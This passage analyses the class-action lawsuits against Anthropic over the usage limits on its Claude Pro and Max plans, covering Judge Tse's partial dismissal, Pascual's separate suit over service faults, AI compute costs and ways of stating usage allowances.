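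Many subscribers fall between these two men and are harder to classify. A hobbyist may build a game for fun and later sell it. An employee may pay for Max personally because the employer won't, then use it both at the office and for a home project. The Act does not specify how a court should treat a subscription with mixed purposes. The problem is unusually common with a tool like Claude Code because the people most likely to reach the weekly cap program for many hours a day, and many of them do it for a living.

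Tse gave Kahn permission to add details about his programming. Those details could revive his CLRA claim if he was building software for his own use. If he was selling it, his lawyers can't leave that out and call the use personal, because federal rules require them to have a factual basis for what they file. The CLRA claim would then depend on Smith. If Kahn had remained the only plaintiff, Tse's order would have left no CLRA claim.

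Losing the CLRA claim would have been costly because the act allows punitive damages, which can exceed what a customer lost, and requires the seller to pay the legal fees of a plaintiff who wins. In an ordinary US contract case, each side usually pays its own lawyers.

Smith's claim would also have failed if Tse had accepted Anthropic's argument that Max is neither a good nor a service under the Act. The argument had some legal support. The California Supreme Court held in *Fairbanks v. Superior Court* (2009) that life insurance is neither, and a judge in the same federal court as Tse reached a similar conclusion about downloaded antivirus software in *Ferrington v. McAfee* (2010). But Anthropic runs Claude on its own computers each time a subscriber sends a request, which looks much more like a service than supplying a copy of a program does.

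### Why the FAL and UCL claims failed

Judge Tse dismissed the false advertising and unfair competition claims because of the remedies the subscribers wanted under them. He did not clear Anthropic's advertising of those charges.

Anthropic got the result it wanted on the unfair competition claims, but not for the reason it had given in August. Tse found the advertising plausibly misleading, rejecting the company's argument about "impermissible leaps", which Mealey's had reported.

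Neither law allows damages, so the subscribers had to show they could seek a court order or restitution. To ask a federal court for an order against future advertising, plaintiffs must show that the advertising is likely to harm them again. Kahn and Smith still subscribe even though they now know how the multipliers work. Tse concluded they had not shown they were entitled to an order making Anthropic change its marketing.

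A customer who has learned the truth can sometimes still seek such an order. In *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018), a woman alleged that wipes advertised as flushable were not. The Ninth Circuit let her seek an order because she wanted to buy flushable wipes in future and could not tell from the package whether the claim had become true. Kahn and Smith could similarly argue that they would like to choose between Anthropic's plans but can't trust the multipliers. They could also add a plaintiff who cancelled Max and would return if the advertising were reliable.

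Either approach is harder now that Anthropic publishes weekly multipliers, because it could argue that a court has nothing left to correct. A company usually cannot defeat a request for a court order just by stopping the disputed conduct after a lawsuit begins, since it could start again once the case ended. But the subscribers would need some reason to think Anthropic might go back to the old wording.

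The subscribers' request for restitution, the return of their money, faced a different problem because they had not explained why damages would be inadequate. Restitution is an equitable remedy, which courts traditionally grant only when damages are not enough. The Ninth Circuit applied this principle to California consumer law in *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), where the plaintiff had dropped her damages claim shortly before trial so that a judge rather than a jury would decide whether buyers of a joint-health drink should get $32 million back. The court did not allow this because she could have sought the same money as damages.

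This is harder to fix because the subscribers' surviving claims already seek damages for overpaying, which would compensate them for much the same loss as restitution. The subscribers' best answer may be that the UCL is easier to satisfy, because a customer can win under it without proving that the company was careless or that the advertisement was part of the contract. If a jury rejected the damages claims on those grounds, restitution might be the only way to recover anything. Federal judges in California have disagreed about whether plaintiffs can keep a restitution claim as a fallback at an early stage of a case.

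The subscribers could also take these claims to a California state court, where *Sonner* does not apply. In *Guzman v. Polaris* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a dismissal on this ground must leave the plaintiff free to refile in state court. The subscribers may decide that refiling is not worthwhile, because their damages claims are still pending in federal court and they would have to pay for two lawsuits over the same advertising.

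### After the order

Each side won something, but the subscribers kept more of what they needed. Glenn Danas, Smith's lawyer, said the ruling let "our most important claims proceed" to the gathering of evidence, NDTV reported. That is fair, because the surviving claims can all lead to damages. He also said the dismissed claims would be straightforward to amend, which seems optimistic for all but Kahn's CLRA claim. Kahn may need to add only a few sentences about his programming, but to revive the FAL and UCL claims, the subscribers must give a convincing reason why damages are inadequate.

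Anthropic normally needs special permission to appeal Tse's refusal to dismiss the surviving claims before the case is over. But it can raise the same arguments again once there is evidence. For instance, if customer surveys showed that nearly all buyers understood "20x" as usage per session, Anthropic could ask for judgment without a trial despite the order of 6 November.

Tse has not decided how much usage the subscribers received, whether the sales pages are part of the contract, or whether Kahn and Smith can represent other customers. The ratios he cited come from the subscribers' calculations, and Anthropic has not yet had to produce its own. His order does not bind judges in other cases, but lawyers who sue AI companies over usage limits can cite it as an example, particularly for its point about disclosures behind links.

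The subscribers had until 2 December to file an amended complaint, according to Radar Digital, but the press had not reported one by 5 December. If they did not file one, Anthropic must respond to the September version by 16 December. An amended complaint filed on 2 December would lead to the same deadline unless Tse set a different one, because federal rules normally give a defendant 14 days to respond.

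Anthropic could respond to a new complaint with another motion to dismiss, at least against the revised claims. Otherwise, it would ordinarily have to file an answer, admitting or denying each of the subscribers' allegations or stating that it lacks the knowledge to do so. It would have a hard time claiming not to know how the weekly caps on Pro and Max compared when Kahn and Smith bought their plans.

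## Whether limits can change while customers are paying

Kahn and Smith mainly object to how Anthropic described Max when it sold them the plans. They also claimed that Anthropic breached its duty of good faith by changing usage limits partway through a billing period, but Tse dismissed that claim in November. Another subscriber, Isabelo Pascual, has sued separately over a similar grievance. He wants money back for about two months in the spring of 2026 when, he alleges, customers paid full price for less usage and a worse product.

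### What Anthropic's terms allow

Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* quotes small print from Anthropic's sales pages, which said that "Price and plans are subject to change at Anthropic's discretion". On its help pages, Anthropic specifically reserves the right to adjust usage limits. According to Infobae, Tse concluded that the company's terms let it change the limits.

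The small print leaves open whether a change can take effect partway through a month that a customer has already paid for. It seems clear that a price increase has to wait for the next payment, because someone who subscribes to Max 20x agrees to a charge "in the amount above now and on a recurring monthly basis". A subscriber could argue that changes to "plans", which appears in the same sentence as "price", must also wait, but Tse apparently did not read Anthropic's terms so narrowly.

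Subscribers can cancel at any time, but this only avoids future charges and doesn't make up for usage lost in the current month. Suppose a Max 20x customer pays $200, and ten days into a thirty-day month Anthropic cuts the weekly cap by a fifth. A customer who uses the full allowance loses a fifth of the remaining twenty days' usage, worth about $27. Pro customers who pay by the year can lose a larger share of what they paid. If the same cut came two months into an annual plan costing about $200, they would lose usage worth about $33, which is more than a month's subscription.

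Anthropic has good reasons to want this freedom, because its computing power is limited and it cannot know months ahead how much work customers will give Claude. If it had to guarantee an allowance for every paid period, it would probably set a lower one to be safe. The freedom also lets it raise limits between payments, as it did in May 2026. Still, it could keep much of this flexibility if it applied cuts only from each customer's next billing date.

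### The duty of good faith

California law reads a duty of good faith and fair dealing into every contract. The parties cannot foresee every way one of them might deprive the other of the contract's benefits, so the duty lets a judge deal with conduct that the wording does not expressly forbid. It is particularly important when one party has discretion over something the other depends on.

In *Perdue v. Crocker National Bank* (1985), for example, customers challenged a six-dollar charge for each bad cheque. Their agreement let the bank set the charge, but the California Supreme Court let the claim continue, holding that the bank had to use this power in good faith.

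However, the duty of good faith cannot override a right that the contract plainly grants. The same court held in *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992) that a landlord could end a lease when the tenant asked to sublet, because the lease expressly allowed it. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a record company had the right either to market some of Tom Waits's recordings or to leave them alone, and a California appeal court refused to use the duty to make it license them. The judges recognised an exception for discretion so wide that one side has promised nothing, but it did not apply because the record company had already paid for its rights.

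Good-faith claims against technology companies can fail early. Another judge in Tse's court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, dismissed a suit by Musi, the developer of a music-streaming app (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Apple had removed the app from its App Store after third parties complained that it violated their intellectual property rights, and Musi accused Apple of breaching their agreement and the duty of good faith. Musi was a business with a developer agreement, while Kahn and Smith ticked a box to accept Anthropic's terms, but consumers who sue over a company's discretion also have to deal with what the contract allows.

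### Why Tse rejected the claim

The main obstacle for Kahn and Smith was that Anthropic's terms allow it to change usage limits, so Tse could treat the changes as something the subscribers had agreed to. This is a reasonable application of *Carma*, though the distinction between that case and *Perdue* is not clear. The subscribers could argue that a company deciding how much usage to supply for a fixed price is much like a bank deciding how much to charge for a fixed service.

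Tse also pointed out that Max subscribers still get more weekly usage than Pro subscribers. This helps to show that Anthropic's promise still meant something, but Max could pass that test even after a large cut. If a customer's weekly cap fell from 100 units to 50 while Pro stayed at 10, the customer would still have five times as much as a Pro subscriber, but only half of what they had the week before. The comparison with Pro also does little to address timing, which was the point of the claim.

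Finally, Tse did not consider the changes a bait and switch, in which a seller attracts customers with an offer it does not mean to honour and then gives them something worse or more expensive. Kahn had written in June that many subscribers were complaining of this. It would be hard to prove, because Max had been on sale for almost four months when Anthropic introduced weekly caps in 2025, and the company gave customers a month's warning and an explanation. Anthropic may have changed its mind about the offer after making it, rather than planning the change from the start.

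The ruling need not conflict with Tse's decision to let the contract claim proceed, because that claim does not depend on a change to the limits. Anthropic had introduced the weekly cap months before Kahn bought Max 5x, and he alleges that the plan fell short from his first day. If Anthropic's terms let it change the limits, it could try to use them to defend a plan that gives only six or ten times Pro's weekly usage, but a right to change a plan later is a poor excuse for never supplying it as described.

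The terms are a better defence against a customer who bought Max 20x in April 2025, when it had no weekly cap, and was still subscribed when the cap took effect. That customer might answer that each monthly payment was a new purchase, made while Anthropic was still advertising "20x more usage". This argument works for payments made after the change, but not for the month in which it took effect.

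The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Kahn and Smith to amend all the dismissed claims. They would probably need to identify particular changes to the limits, with dates and amounts, and explain why Anthropic made them in bad faith. A cut to keep the service running for everyone would look like a legitimate use of discretion, but a cut designed to make customers buy extra usage would not. Kahn says he sometimes bought extra usage when he ran out, but he has not publicly produced any evidence that Anthropic had that motive.

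The subscribers might ask about SemiAnalysis's October finding that two Max 20x accounts had different limits, though it may concern different changes from the ones Kahn and Smith had in mind.

### Pascual's lawsuit over the spring of 2026

Pascual sued in the same federal court in July 2026, in what Varona (2026) called "yet another proposed class action" over Anthropic's usage limits. The case covers Pro and Max customers who bought directly from Anthropic between 4 March and 6 May, according to *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), a summary in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks.

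One of Pascual's complaints is about a change on 26 March, after which customers went through their five-hour session limits faster during peak hours on weekdays. If, hypothetically, a programming job used 10% of the session allowance in the evening and 15% at peak times, a customer could finish ten jobs in an evening session but only six in a peak one. If Anthropic left the weekly cap unchanged, people with flexible hours could make up the difference at night or at weekends, but people who needed Claude during the working day could not.

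Pascual also complains about problems in Anthropic's systems, which he says the company acknowledged between March and April. By his account, these problems weakened Claude Code's reasoning, made it lose track of its work and repeat tasks, and used up customers' allowances faster than expected.

Faults like these can reduce how much work customers get done without any change to the limits. Suppose Claude Code normally needs 200,000 tokens to repair a piece of software. If it loses the record of its earlier work and has to repeat part of the job, the repair might take 350,000 tokens, all of which count against the limit. The customer then gets 43% fewer repairs from the same limit, and the repairs may also be worse.

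Anthropic responded by resetting customers' limits, and on 6 May it raised them and dropped the peak-hour rule. Its announcement of the May changes confirms the peak-hour reductions, but does not establish how much usage customers lost or whether Anthropic owed them anything for it.

Pascual objects that nobody got a refund for the weeks before the improvement. The resets gave customers some compensation, but unevenly, since a customer who had used 90% of an allowance gained a lot and one who had used 10% gained almost nothing. Resets also could not make up for time spent correcting Claude's mistakes. The higher limits in May did not help anyone who had already cancelled.

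The sums at stake for each person are small. The period from 4 March to 6 May covers about two monthly payments, or $40 on Pro, $200 on Max 5x and $400 on Max 20x. As an illustration, if a court decided the service had been worth a quarter less than its price, the refunds would be $10, $50 and $100.

The terms that defeated Kahn and Smith's good-faith claim also apply to Pascual. They seem to give Anthropic a strong defence of the peak-hour rule, because making a session limit run out sooner at busy times is a change to usage limits. Anthropic would presumably cite Tse's ruling.

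The terms are a less obvious defense against claims about the faults. Anthropic decided to adopt the peak-hour rule but presumably did not decide to make Claude Code forgetful, and a right to change limits is different from a right to supply a defective product. Software companies usually protect themselves against claims about defects with a separate disclaimer of any promise of fault-free service. Pascual's best argument may therefore be about the period after Anthropic knew of the problems, if it kept charging the full price while it looked for a fix.

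The press seems not to have covered the case since early August. As of early December, it had reported no response from Anthropic to Pascual's allegations and no ruling on them.

### Misdescribed at the sale, or worse afterwards

Both lawsuits are about customers who felt they had paid too much for too little usage, but they allege different wrongs:

| | Kahn and Smith's main claims | Pascual's case |
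|---|---|---|
| Alleged wrong | Anthropic described Max misleadingly | Anthropic supplied a reduced and faulty service |
| Plans | Max | Pro and Max |
| Comparison | Max with Pro, at the same time | Claude in spring 2026 with Claude at its normal level |
| Most useful evidence | Sales pages, buyers' understanding of them, weekly caps on each plan | Changes in limits, records of faults, customers' usage before and after |
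| Anthropic's likely answer | The multipliers apply to each session | The terms allow changes |

The peak-hour rule shows how much the theories differ. Suppose it cut Pro's session allowance from 1 unit to 0.7 and Max 20x's from 20 units to 14. Max 20x would still give exactly twenty times as much as Pro, so the advertisement would be no less accurate. But every customer who filled sessions at peak times would get 30% less work done, which is Pascual's complaint. If Max 20x had instead always given ten times Pro's weekly usage, with no faults or changes, Kahn would have a good case but Pascual would not.

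For a misdescription claim, the subscribers need to know what a buyer saw on the day of purchase and what the weekly caps on Pro and Max were that day. They also need evidence of how ordinary buyers understood the offer and how much less they would have paid if it had been accurate. Anthropic's sales pages and its July 2025 emails already provide part of this. How well Claude was running that week is mostly irrelevant.

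Pascual needs a record of how the service changed over time, which is harder for customers to assemble because their usage pages show only percentages. Someone who remembers that a weekly allowance used to last until Friday may be right, but may also have started giving Claude longer jobs. Dobrushskiy's measurements in late February, which put a dollar value on the weekly cap of each Max plan, could serve as a rough baseline, but they would be much more useful with a similar test from April on the same kind of work. If Pascual gets as far as discovery, Anthropic's logs are likely to be far better evidence than either.

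Pascual also has to account for differences between customers. Someone who used Claude only for chat in the evenings may have lost nothing from the peak-hour rule or the faults in Claude Code, whereas Kahn can argue that every buyer saw much the same advertisement, however they used Claude. But Pascual does not need to prove that anyone misunderstood "20x more usage", and his case can include Pro customers, who never bought a multiplier.

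Some customers' experiences fit both theories. In a passage that Tse cited, Smith alleges that he had to ration or postpone his use of Claude after he upgraded to Max 5x. A weekly cap of less than five times Pro's could have caused that, but so could a temporary fault that wasted his allowance, depending on the timing.

Kahn bought Max 20x on 21 April 2026, about two weeks before the end of Pascual's period, and was reaching his weekly limits within weeks. His last seven weeks on Max 5x also fall within that period. If Claude Code was repeating work at the time, part of what he noticed may have come from the faults rather than the size of the cap. That would not weaken his claim about the advertising, which depends on the ratio between the plans. But he could not use how quickly his allowance ran out that spring to measure how far Max 20x fell short of twenty times Pro.

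## What rising AI costs have to do with the dispute

The peak-hour rule in Pascual's case rationed computing power, and so do the weekly caps that Kahn and Smith complain about. Anthropic uses computing power on every request, but it charges subscribers the same monthly fee no matter how many requests they send.

### Why a flat price is hard to sustain

Netflix and Spotify can charge a flat fee because serving one more customer costs them very little. An AI company pays for each answer, so a heavy user can cost it far more than a light one, as PYMNTS's *Claude Max Customer Sues Anthropic Over Usage Limits* pointed out in June. The customers most likely to buy an expensive plan are also the most expensive to serve. Once they have paid, they can make more requests at no extra charge until they reach a limit.

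Gyms have a similar problem with their most frequent members, but a member can use only one treadmill at a time, while a Claude subscriber can start several agents and leave them working overnight. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's most powerful public model can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, copies of the model that handle parts of a job.

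The research firm Forrester made the same point about Anthropic's business customers. *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* argues that the old fixed fees made sense only if most people used a small fraction of what they had paid for, which stopped being true with agents and automated scripts.

### What a month of coding would cost

Developers whose own software uses Claude through Anthropic's API pay $8 for each million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 for each million it writes. Rereading material from the cache costs $0.20 per million.

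Suppose a programmer has one agent running through the working day, for 22 days a month. The agent sends the model 400 requests a day, or 8,800 a month, because it needs a new request each time it opens a file or runs a test. The volumes in this table are assumptions, but the prices are real:

| | Tokens per request | Price per million | Cost per request | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work, read from the cache | 100,000 | $0.20 | $0.02 | $176 |
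| New input | 2,500 | $8 | $0.02 | $176 |
| Output | 1,000 | $40 | $0.04 | $352 |
| Total | 103,500 | | $0.08 | $704 |

The programmer would pay $704 at API prices, three and a half times the price of the $200 plan. This leaves out any charge for adding material to the cache. Without caching, the programmer would pay full price for all 102,500 input tokens each time, and the month would cost $7,568.

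The total depends heavily on how the customer works. Someone who sends 30 chat messages each working day, where each message involves 10,000 cached tokens, 500 new tokens and a 500-token answer, would use about $17 worth of Fable in a month. If the programmer's agent kept up its pace day and night for 30 days, it would use $2,880 worth.

Real estimates vary just as widely. PYMNTS put the value of a $200 plan to power users at $600 to $1,500 a month, without giving a source. In February, Dobrushskiy measured it at about $4,730 for a customer who reached every weekly cap. Both figures could be right, since many heavy users presumably leave part of their allowance unused.

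API prices presumably include a profit, so these amounts are higher than Anthropic's costs. In the example above, the company would lose money on the programmer only if serving Claude cost it more than about 28% of the API price ($200 ÷ $704). The example also assumes the programmer uses only Fable, Anthropic's most expensive public model. But subscribers can spend only half of their weekly limit on Fable, and Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding.

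A flat price can still work if there are enough light users. If 90 of 100 subscribers to the $200 plan use $17 worth of Claude each and the other ten use $704 worth each, the average is $86. If heavy users rise to 30 of every 100, the average becomes $223, more than the plan's price, even though no individual has changed how they work. The seller then has to raise the price, limit the heavy users or find a cheaper way to run the model.

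### Why bills rise while AI gets cheaper

Running AI has become much cheaper by one important measure, the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a standard test. Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year across five tests in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could match it for 0.04 cents a question.

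How fast AI costs have fallen depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of solving problems fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only about threefold on another. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may come from subsidies rather than better technology. If so, prices could fall more slowly once investors want profits.

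But even a 13-fold fall in price does not give customers smaller bills if they switch to stronger models. A programmer who spent $100 a month could get the same results a year later for about $8, but few programmers want last year's results if a stronger model can do jobs that the old one could not. The price of the strongest model falls much less than the price of a fixed score. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, for example, it cut input and output prices by a fifth.

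People also use many more tokens. In the example above, switching from chat to one agent running during working hours multiplies the bill by 41, which would cancel out almost a year and a half of price falls at Roodman and Bye's rate. Gizmodo reported that when Fable 5 came out in June, some subscribers complained that it used up their allowance far faster than earlier models. Customers can also choose to pay twice as much per token for Fable 5.2's fast mode.

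Costs have also risen in a less visible way, because newer Claude models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, according to *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI. At an unchanged price per token, a developer who moved to a newer model would pay about 30% more to process the same document.

Anthropic's spending has grown despite the falling cost of each result. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure presumably includes training new models, so it does not measure the cost of serving subscribers. "Soaring AI costs" is a fair description of the industry, though not of Kahn's complaint.

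### How sellers have responded

Anthropic added its weekly caps in 2025 after some customers ran Claude Code around the clock. Outside agent programs such as OpenClaw make such use easy. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped subscribers from running these programs on their flat-rate plans and directed them to the API, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Subscribers could still run the same programs there, but would pay for every token.

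In May, Anthropic announced a broader change. Automated use, including outside apps built with its agent toolkit, would stop counting against subscribers' ordinary limits and instead draw on a separate monthly credit at API prices. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* reported credits of $20 on Pro, $100 on Max 5x and $200 on Max 20x, and argued that they would almost certainly cover less work than the subscription had. At Fable 5.2's prices, $200 pays for 2,500 of the agent requests in the example, enough for a little over six working days.

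The change never took effect. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* records that the company paused it on 15 June, the day it was due to start, and that automated use still counts against subscription limits. Forrester nevertheless describes the separate credits as if they were in force. Since 7 October, Max customers have had monthly API credits in addition to their usual allowance, a better deal for them than the plan announced in May.

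The abandoned plan set credits for the two larger subscriptions at five and ten times Pro's. These ratios match the subscriptions' relative prices and the weekly usage ratios Anthropic now gives. If Anthropic had sold all subscription usage in dollars at those ratios, customers would have had no reason to think the $200 subscription offered twenty times Pro's usage.

Business plans have already moved further towards metered pricing. Forrester reports that Anthropic used to charge businesses $40 or $200 per user per month, and that in May it announced fees of $10 for nontechnical staff and $20 for programmers, plus charges for token use. If the earlier examples were employees, the chat user would cost $27 a month and the programmer $724. Companies with mostly light users can save money this way, but a few programmers who use it heavily can push a company far over budget. Forrester's clients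 reacted badly, and some complained that Anthropic had presented the change as a benefit.

Anthropic has mostly kept subscription prices for individuals the same and changed what the subscriptions include. It considered removing Fable 5 from them, but in July it let Max customers use half of their limits on the model. Pro customers got a one-time $100 credit, after which they would pay API prices. The Decoder said competition was the likely reason for the reversal, because OpenAI had released a similarly capable model at a third of the cost.

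Some changes have favored customers. Anthropic extended a temporary 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits to the end of August (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). It then announced a permanent 25% increase from 14 September (Saini, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, 2026). If both percentages apply to the same ordinary limit, a customer who ordinarily had 100 units had 150 in the summer and 125 in the autumn, a sixth less.

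Rivals face the same pressures. In *Updates to Ultra and Pro* (June 2025), Truell announced a $200 plan for Cursor, a programming tool that runs on models from Anthropic and other companies. He said heavy users wanted more predictable bills than metered pricing gave them. At the same time, Cursor's cheaper plan switched from counting requests to measuring the computing used, which protects a seller when some requests cost far more than others.

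Google has competed on price, cutting its top plan from $250 to $200 a month and its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99, PYMNTS reported in June. It has also tightened at least one limit. Customers of Antigravity, its programming tool, found that they had to wait days to use Claude models again on a plan advertised with "No weekly rate limit". One asked for an explanation in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Why is "No weekly rate limit" no longer true?*, and another later reported that the description had become "Highest weekly rate limits". If their account is right, Google limited usage before it corrected the advertisement.

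By mid-2026, Anthropic, Cursor and Google were all charging $200 a month for a top plan. When rivals charge the same price, a company that needs to save computing power has a strong reason to reduce the usage allowance rather than raise the price. Customers notice a higher price at once, but they may take weeks to notice a smaller allowance, and may then blame their own habits.

### Whether costs help either side

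The cost of computing explains why Max has limits, but Kahn and Smith object to how Anthropic described those limits. Higher costs may be a good reason to provide less usage, but they would not excuse advertising more than subscribers receive.

Anthropic could also argue that sensible buyers know computing is expensive and would not expect twenty times Pro's monthly usage for ten times the price. This argument would be weak, because bulk discounts are common and Anthropic itself put "Save 50%" beside the $200 plan. Buyers would also have to know something about the cost of running Claude, which Anthropic does not discuss on its sales pages.

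The subscribers could point to costs as a possible motive for deception, since a large multiplier helps sell a plan and a weekly cap makes the plan cheaper to supply. But Anthropic chose the multipliers before it had a weekly cap, so its failure to update the sales pages looks more like carelessness than an attempt to deceive.

Cursor's $200 Ultra plan may help the subscribers' case more than anything about costs. Truell advertised it as offering "20x more usage than Pro", the same words Anthropic used. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Question about Sonnet 4 costs and the Ultra plan*, Pro includes $20 of AI usage and Ultra $400, each with an unspecified bonus. Leaving the bonuses aside, Ultra therefore includes twenty times as much usage as Pro, at half the price per dollar of usage. A programmer who had compared the two companies' plans could easily have assumed that Anthropic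 meant the same thing. There is no public sign that Kahn or Smith had compared them, and one competitor's plan proves little about ordinary buyers.

### Ways to state a limit

Cursor's dollar amounts are one of several ways to tell customers how much they are buying. Each leaves the seller some room to change the plan later:

| Statement | Example | What a buyer can check | What the seller can still change |
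|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | Ten times Pro's weekly usage | Very little without an account on each plan | The amount on every plan, if the ratio stays the same |
| Message count | At least 900 short messages every five hours | Whether short messages run out too soon | The allowance for longer messages, and any other caps |
| Token budget | 100 million tokens a month (invented) | The exact amount used | The models on offer and how they split text |
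| Dollar credit | $400 of usage a month | The amount used, against a public price list | The price list |
| Metered price | $8 and $40 per million tokens | Every charge | Future prices |

A multiplier suits a seller whose computing supply is uncertain, because the seller can raise or cut the limits on every plan together without changing the multiplier, as Anthropic did with the 25% increase. But buyers can't tell from a multiplier how much work any plan allows.

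Message counts are easier to understand, but Anthropic assumed relatively short conversations and a less demanding model when it gave the figure of 900 for the $200 plan, so the number would have meant little to a programmer. In the example above, one instruction that keeps an agent busy all day produces 400 requests and uses $32 worth of computing, while a chat message costs less than three cents. A seller that promised 900 messages of any kind would risk very large losses.

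Tokens measure the work more closely, but a single total for all tokens would be a crude measure because a token of Fable's output costs far more than a token it reads from the cache. A fixed token budget would also cover less text if a newer model split text into more tokens. If the same text took 30% more tokens, 100 million tokens would cover only as much text as 77 million did before.

A dollar credit deals with both problems, because expensive tokens use up more of it and customers can look up the prices. It is probably the best of these options for someone comparing plans, though the customer still depends on the price list. The seller gives up some freedom to cut allowances quietly when computing is scarce. Anthropic may also want to avoid announcing that $200 buys several thousand dollars' worth of Claude, because developers who pay API prices would ask why they pay so much more.

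Metered pricing is the most exact method, and it shifts the risk of heavy use from the seller to the customer. Subscribers who buy usage credits already pay this way. But bills are hard to predict even when the price of a token is known, because it is hard to estimate how many tokens an agent will need. Customers must also buy the credits in advance and generally cannot get a refund, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, and credits bought from 7 December 2026 will normally expire after a year.

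Anthropic could have avoided this dispute without choosing any of the more exact methods. It has since added a time period to each multiplier on its pricing page without committing to a fixed amount of computing, so the cost of running Claude is a poor excuse for having left the periods out.

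## What the subscribers must still prove

Tse let the main claims proceed without weighing any evidence. To win money for Max buyers as a group, Kahn and Smith still have to obtain Anthropic's records, persuade Tse to certify a class, and prove that the advertising misled ordinary buyers and cost them money. Anthropic can ask for judgment without a trial after the two sides have gathered evidence, and they can settle at any time.

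Schedules in the same court vary a lot. When authors sued Anthropic for copying their books, the judge ordered in October 2024 that arguments over certification begin the following March and set a trial for December 2025, according to *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement Jan 15 2026* (2026). In a slower case, against a Californian health insurer, the *Roiz et al. v. California Physicians Service et al 2026.08.05 SCHEDULING ORDER* (2026) sets a December 2027 deadline for the plaintiffs to request certification, sixteen months after the judge heard the motions to dismiss. At that pace, Kahn and Smith would request it in early 2028.

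### Anthropic's records

The subscribers' most important request will probably be for the weekly caps on Pro and both Max plans on every date since August 2025. The subscribers could then calculate the multipliers from the actual caps instead of from the hours in an email.

The subscribers can also ask how Anthropic chose its wording. In July 2025 it added "per session" to one sales page but not to others. Employees' messages from that time might show whether someone judged the other pages clear enough or nobody considered them. That could help settle whether Anthropic was careless. Companies also commonly test different versions of a sales page on different visitors. If Anthropic did this and sold fewer subscriptions when the page included "per session", that would be strong evidence that the missing words mattered to buyers.

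Research on how customers understood the offer would be especially useful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used such research against AT&T, which had slowed data speeds for customers on "unlimited" plans. People in AT&T's own focus groups objected to the idea and felt that "unlimited should mean unlimited", according to the FTC's announcement, quoted in Coverage Critic (2019). Anthropic may have no comparable research.

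Anthropic can seek evidence too. Its lawyers can question Kahn and Smith under oath about which pages they read and what they thought "20x" meant. Kahn's work with Claude Code would probably also show what sort of software he was building.

### Whether buyers can sue as a group

Many consumer companies require customers to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time, and the Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Anthropic's terms send disputes to court instead, so a class action is possible.

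The subscribers must then satisfy Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which sets the conditions for certifying a class. They should have little trouble showing that there are enough buyers, and Anthropic can identify them from its billing records. The quality of the records can determine how large a class is. In the authors' case, the judge certified a class for books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries but left out a third collection because of missing metadata, according to The Decoder's *"Napster-style" piracy allegations put Anthropic at risk of a billion-dollar class action* (2025).

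Anthropic is more likely to argue that buyers did not all see the same claims. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit overturned the certification of a class of car buyers, partly because many had probably never seen the advertisements for the car's braking system. Max buyers are in a better position because people who subscribe on Claude.com ordinarily see a screen with the price and the multiplier.

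But the wording around that screen may have varied. Engadget reported that on 7 August 2026, about eight weeks after Kahn sued, Anthropic updated a support page about Max's limits. The subscribers will need copies of the sales and help pages from each part of the class period. Anyone who bought Max through a page that said "per session" probably does not belong in the class.

Kahn's proposed class period starts before the weekly caps did, so it includes customers who cancelled before the caps took effect. It also includes people who subscribed in May 2025, had no weekly cap for the first few months, and then kept paying the same price with one. Tse could exclude the customers who cancelled and put those who stayed in a separate subclass. That subclass would need its own representative, and Kahn would be a poor choice, having bought Max in 2026, after the caps began.

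Kahn's class also runs "to the present", which now includes people who bought the plans after 30 October 2026, when Anthropic began publishing weekly multipliers. Those buyers have much less reason to complain, so the class probably needs an end date.

The subscribers must also account for customers who never reached a cap. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that class members who lost nothing cannot collect damages, though the Ninth Circuit held a year later, in *Olean v. Bumble Bee Foods*, that a class can include some of them. Most buyers may have lost nothing if the harm was running out of usage, so the subscribers will want to argue that the advertising inflated the price, which would have harmed every buyer.

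For the CLRA claim, Tse would also have to separate personal users from commercial ones. Kahn's class definition excludes companies but not freelancers. A company name on the bill would identify some business customers, and everyone else could state on a claim form what they used Claude for. Anthropic would object that it could not question thousands of people about their answers. Tse could certify the contract and negligent misrepresentation claims for all buyers and deal with the CLRA claim separately.

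Smith is the only plaintiff who still has a CLRA claim, and the upgrade Tse mentions for him is to Max 5x. If Smith never had Max 20x, Anthropic could argue that he is not a suitable representative for people who did. The evidence of a shortfall is much stronger for Max 20x.

Certification would put more pressure on Anthropic to settle. The authors' copyright class action ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, which a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Copyright Claimholders' Class Action Against Anthropic*. But copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, while Max buyers are arguing over part of a $100 or $200 monthly fee.

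### Proving that the advertising misled buyers

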